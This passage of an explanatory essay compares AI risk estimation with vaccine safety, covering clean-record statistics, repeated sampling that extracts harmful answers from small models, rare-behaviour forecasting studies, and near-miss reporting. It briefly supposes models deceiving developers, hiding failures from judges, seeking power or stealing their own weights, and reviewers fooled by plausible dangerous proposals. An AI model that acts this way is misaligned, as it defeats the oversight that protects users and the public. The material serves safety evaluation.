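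More users don't help with this second problem. The provider can learn a great deal about one update from a billion conversations, but that update is still only one observation of how often its updates are faulty. After 500 updates without a fault, the rule of three still allows up to 1 faulty update in 167, or about one every three years at about one update a week.

A provider should therefore check each update for shared faults, before and during its release, and group reports by version. If failures were independent, the chatbot in the example would harm about 2 people a week, so six cases on the day after an update would be very unlikely by chance. The provider should then stop the release without waiting for more cases.

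### How little a clean record shows

By the rule of three, if n conversations have passed without a harmful event, the risk per conversation could still be as high as 3/n. At that risk, another n conversations next year would produce 3 events, whether n is a thousand or a trillion. The upper limit on risk per conversation falls as the record grows, but a provider with a longer record usually has more users to protect as well. If use triples next year, the same risk would produce 9 events.

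Three events that each harmed a million people would be far worse than three more sore arms. For harms on that scale, counting years is more natural than counting conversations. If p is the yearly chance of a catastrophe, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest yearly chance still compatible with the record.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly chance still compatible |
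|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

The true risk could be far lower than the limits in the table, but the record can't establish that it is. A 1% yearly chance of harming 10 million people amounts to an average of 100,000 people harmed a year. Ruling out a chance that high would take 300 years without such an event.

The calculation also assumes that the chance stays the same. ChatGPT came out four years ago, but if only models from the past year can cause a particular catastrophe, the relevant record is one year long and the limit is 95% instead of 53%. The chance can also change when an agent gets new permissions. Years of safe work by an agent that can only read files are weak evidence of what it would do if it could make payments.

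A record may also look clean because nobody noticed the harm. Abraham and colleagues warn that "no evidenced occurrence" means an absence of evidence rather than "evidence of absence". If a monitor catches only a share s of events, the number of events still compatible with a clean record rises from 3 to 3/s. VAERS caught 22% of Guillain-Barré syndrome cases after the swine flu vaccine, and at that rate 14 events could have occurred without a single report.

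### People who search for failures

Some people deliberately look for rare failures in AI systems and repeat any they find, whereas nobody tries to have a rare bad reaction to a vaccine. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five small models, without using any tricks to defeat their safeguards. The table gives the share of questions that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer per question | 10,000 answers per question |
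|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

(The single answer was the one formed by taking the model's most probable word at each step, and the others were random samples.)

If a question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who asks it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting one. With 30,000 attempts, the chance is 95%. A provider can block an account that repeats a question thousands of times, but it can't do this for a model whose weights it has published. Larger models may resist better, but repeated asking can still produce any failure that remains possible.

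People who succeed also have good reason to hide it. They can spread their attempts over many accounts, and they are unlikely to report a weakness they intend to use. Failure rates among ordinary users are therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker can achieve. The model might also hide a failure, which is why California's SB 53 counts some deception of the developer as a critical safety incident. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that the language-model judge would not recognise.

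### Testing each release like a batch

Providers could test each new version of a model before release, as vaccine makers test each batch. The 1955 polio vaccine failures show how such tests can miss a fault. Besides the Cutter batches that passed, Langmuir and colleagues describe a batch from another manufacturer, Wyeth. In Maryland, polio appeared in children vaccinated with it and in their contacts, in a pattern that made coincidence unlikely. Several laboratories tested the batch extensively in cell cultures and monkeys but never found live virus.

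One possible reason is the size of the sample. If 1 dose in 1,000 contains live virus, a test of 100 doses will miss it 90% of the time. An AI provider can run millions of tests, but finding a very rare answer by brute force is still expensive. Angell and colleagues developed a cheaper method:

1. They alter the model's internal signals to make a version that gives harmful answers more often.
2. They collect answers from that unsafe version, and a judge marks the harmful ones.
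3. They give each harmful answer a weight, which is the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's.
4. They add up the weights and divide by the number of answers collected.

For example, suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to write them. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The estimated rate for the original model is then 50 × 1/1,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers directly from the original model would probably have found no harmful ones. In their tests, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's weights, and they tried it only on single questions to fairly small models, not on long conversations or agents.

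More testing will not reveal a harm if the tests leave out the condition that triggers it. Injecting more uninfected animals with Lot 100 would have found nothing, and running the same prompts more times may also miss the conditions that matter. It therefore helps to control how a product is made as well as test it. The Cutter incident led to modern US rules on vaccine manufacturing, according to *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines*. For AI, similar rules might cover the sources of training data and who may change a model or its instructions.

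### Learning from near misses

A batch that fails its test for live virus harms nobody, but it shows that the process doesn't kill the virus reliably, so the batches that passed should be checked again. Sidhu and colleagues report that established high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

Counting near misses is useful mainly because they are much more common than disasters. Suppose agents carry out 10 million tasks and propose a dangerous action in 10,000 of them. An automatic filter stops all but 100, and human reviewers stop 99 of those. One harmful action is too few to reveal a trend, but the provider would notice if the number of dangerous actions reaching the reviewers rose from 100 to 200.

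However, near misses may not predict catastrophes. In the example, they do so only while reviewers keep stopping 99 out of 100 dangerous proposals. If a new model's dangerous proposals are more plausible, reviewers might approve half of them. Near misses would then fall from 99 to 50 while harmful actions rose from 1 to 50, and a manager who looked only at near misses would think that safety had improved.

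A provider can guard against this by giving reviewers harmless imitations of dangerous proposals and measuring how many they catch. Staff should also be free to report near misses without penalty, since they could meet a target for reducing near misses by reporting fewer of them.

Near misses may reveal little about a catastrophe that has different causes. How often an agent deletes the wrong file by accident may not indicate whether it would steal its own weights. Lot 100 produced no mild warning signs before the children were exposed to RSV. Near misses are probably most useful for predicting accidents that must get past the same safeguards, and much less useful for predicting sabotage or harms that occur only after an unfamiliar trigger.

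### Forecasting rare behaviour from a smaller sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the idea of a near miss into numbers. Instead of recording only whether a model failed, they measure how close it came on each query and use the closest cases to predict the worst ones in wider use. The method has five steps:

1. Collect test queries of the kind that the model will receive in use.
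2. For each query, measure the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This can mean sampling many answers, or calculating the probability of one particular harmful text directly.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the fraction of queries that score above ψ.
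5. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, set S to 1/n, find the score on the line and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, these values follow a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is close to a straight line on this scale.

Suppose, as an invented example, that in a test of 1,000 queries the riskiest 1% each have at least a 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the behaviour, and the single riskiest has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. Between the riskiest 1 in 100 and the riskiest 1 in 1,000, the size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, it falls by a third of its remaining value with each further tenfold increase in queries.

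| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

Asking each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have produced no failures. But the forecast is that a million queries would include one that fails about once in 15 attempts.

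Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Anthropic's Claude models. To test for misuse, they had another model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant and checked whether any made the assistant choose power-seeking or similar options in multiple-choice questions. They compared the forecasts with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In the table, an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

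| What they forecast | Average error | Average error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a specific harmful text from the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries likely to elicit a key harmful word (1,000 test queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful text in all use (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest chance of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

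An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even large relative errors were small in absolute terms. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

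The largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, for example from 100 queries to 100,000. A provider with a test set of a million queries and billions of real ones a day would soon need a longer extrapolation. Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, and did not study attackers who change their approach in response to the model's answers.

### Later tests of the forecasts

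Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast on their reworded questions. They used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the test was easy, because the unseen set was little more than twice the size of the first, and the random split put versions of the same questions in both sets.

Forecasts were less accurate in a harder test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took real chatbot messages that had been marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that any one message would make a model begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast based on 250 messages underestimated the highest chance among another 2,050 by a factor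 of about 60.

They explain that the forecast fails badly when the test set lacks a rare kind of query. Suppose 1 prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of these, while ten billion real prompts would contain about 100. If ordinary prompts carry no information about the rare ones, a better formula won't help. The same objection applies to near misses, since the closest calls in the test may have nothing to do with the worst failures in use.

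Providers can't raise every forecast to compensate, because Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts on other measures, including reply length and a standard toxicity score, were too high on average. They propose training the model instead, until its highest risks fall close to the line. On the toxic messages, a version of this training that changed the model very little reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. It improved the forecast for 33 of 40 groups of messages held out from the training.

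The training needs examples of the rare queries, so it can't prepare a model for a trigger nobody has thought of. It can also make a model more predictable by making it worse. In one experiment, where a model had to keep a password secret, training without safeguards cut the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore restrict changes that would raise the risk, and advise checking the trained model with measurements that weren't used in training.
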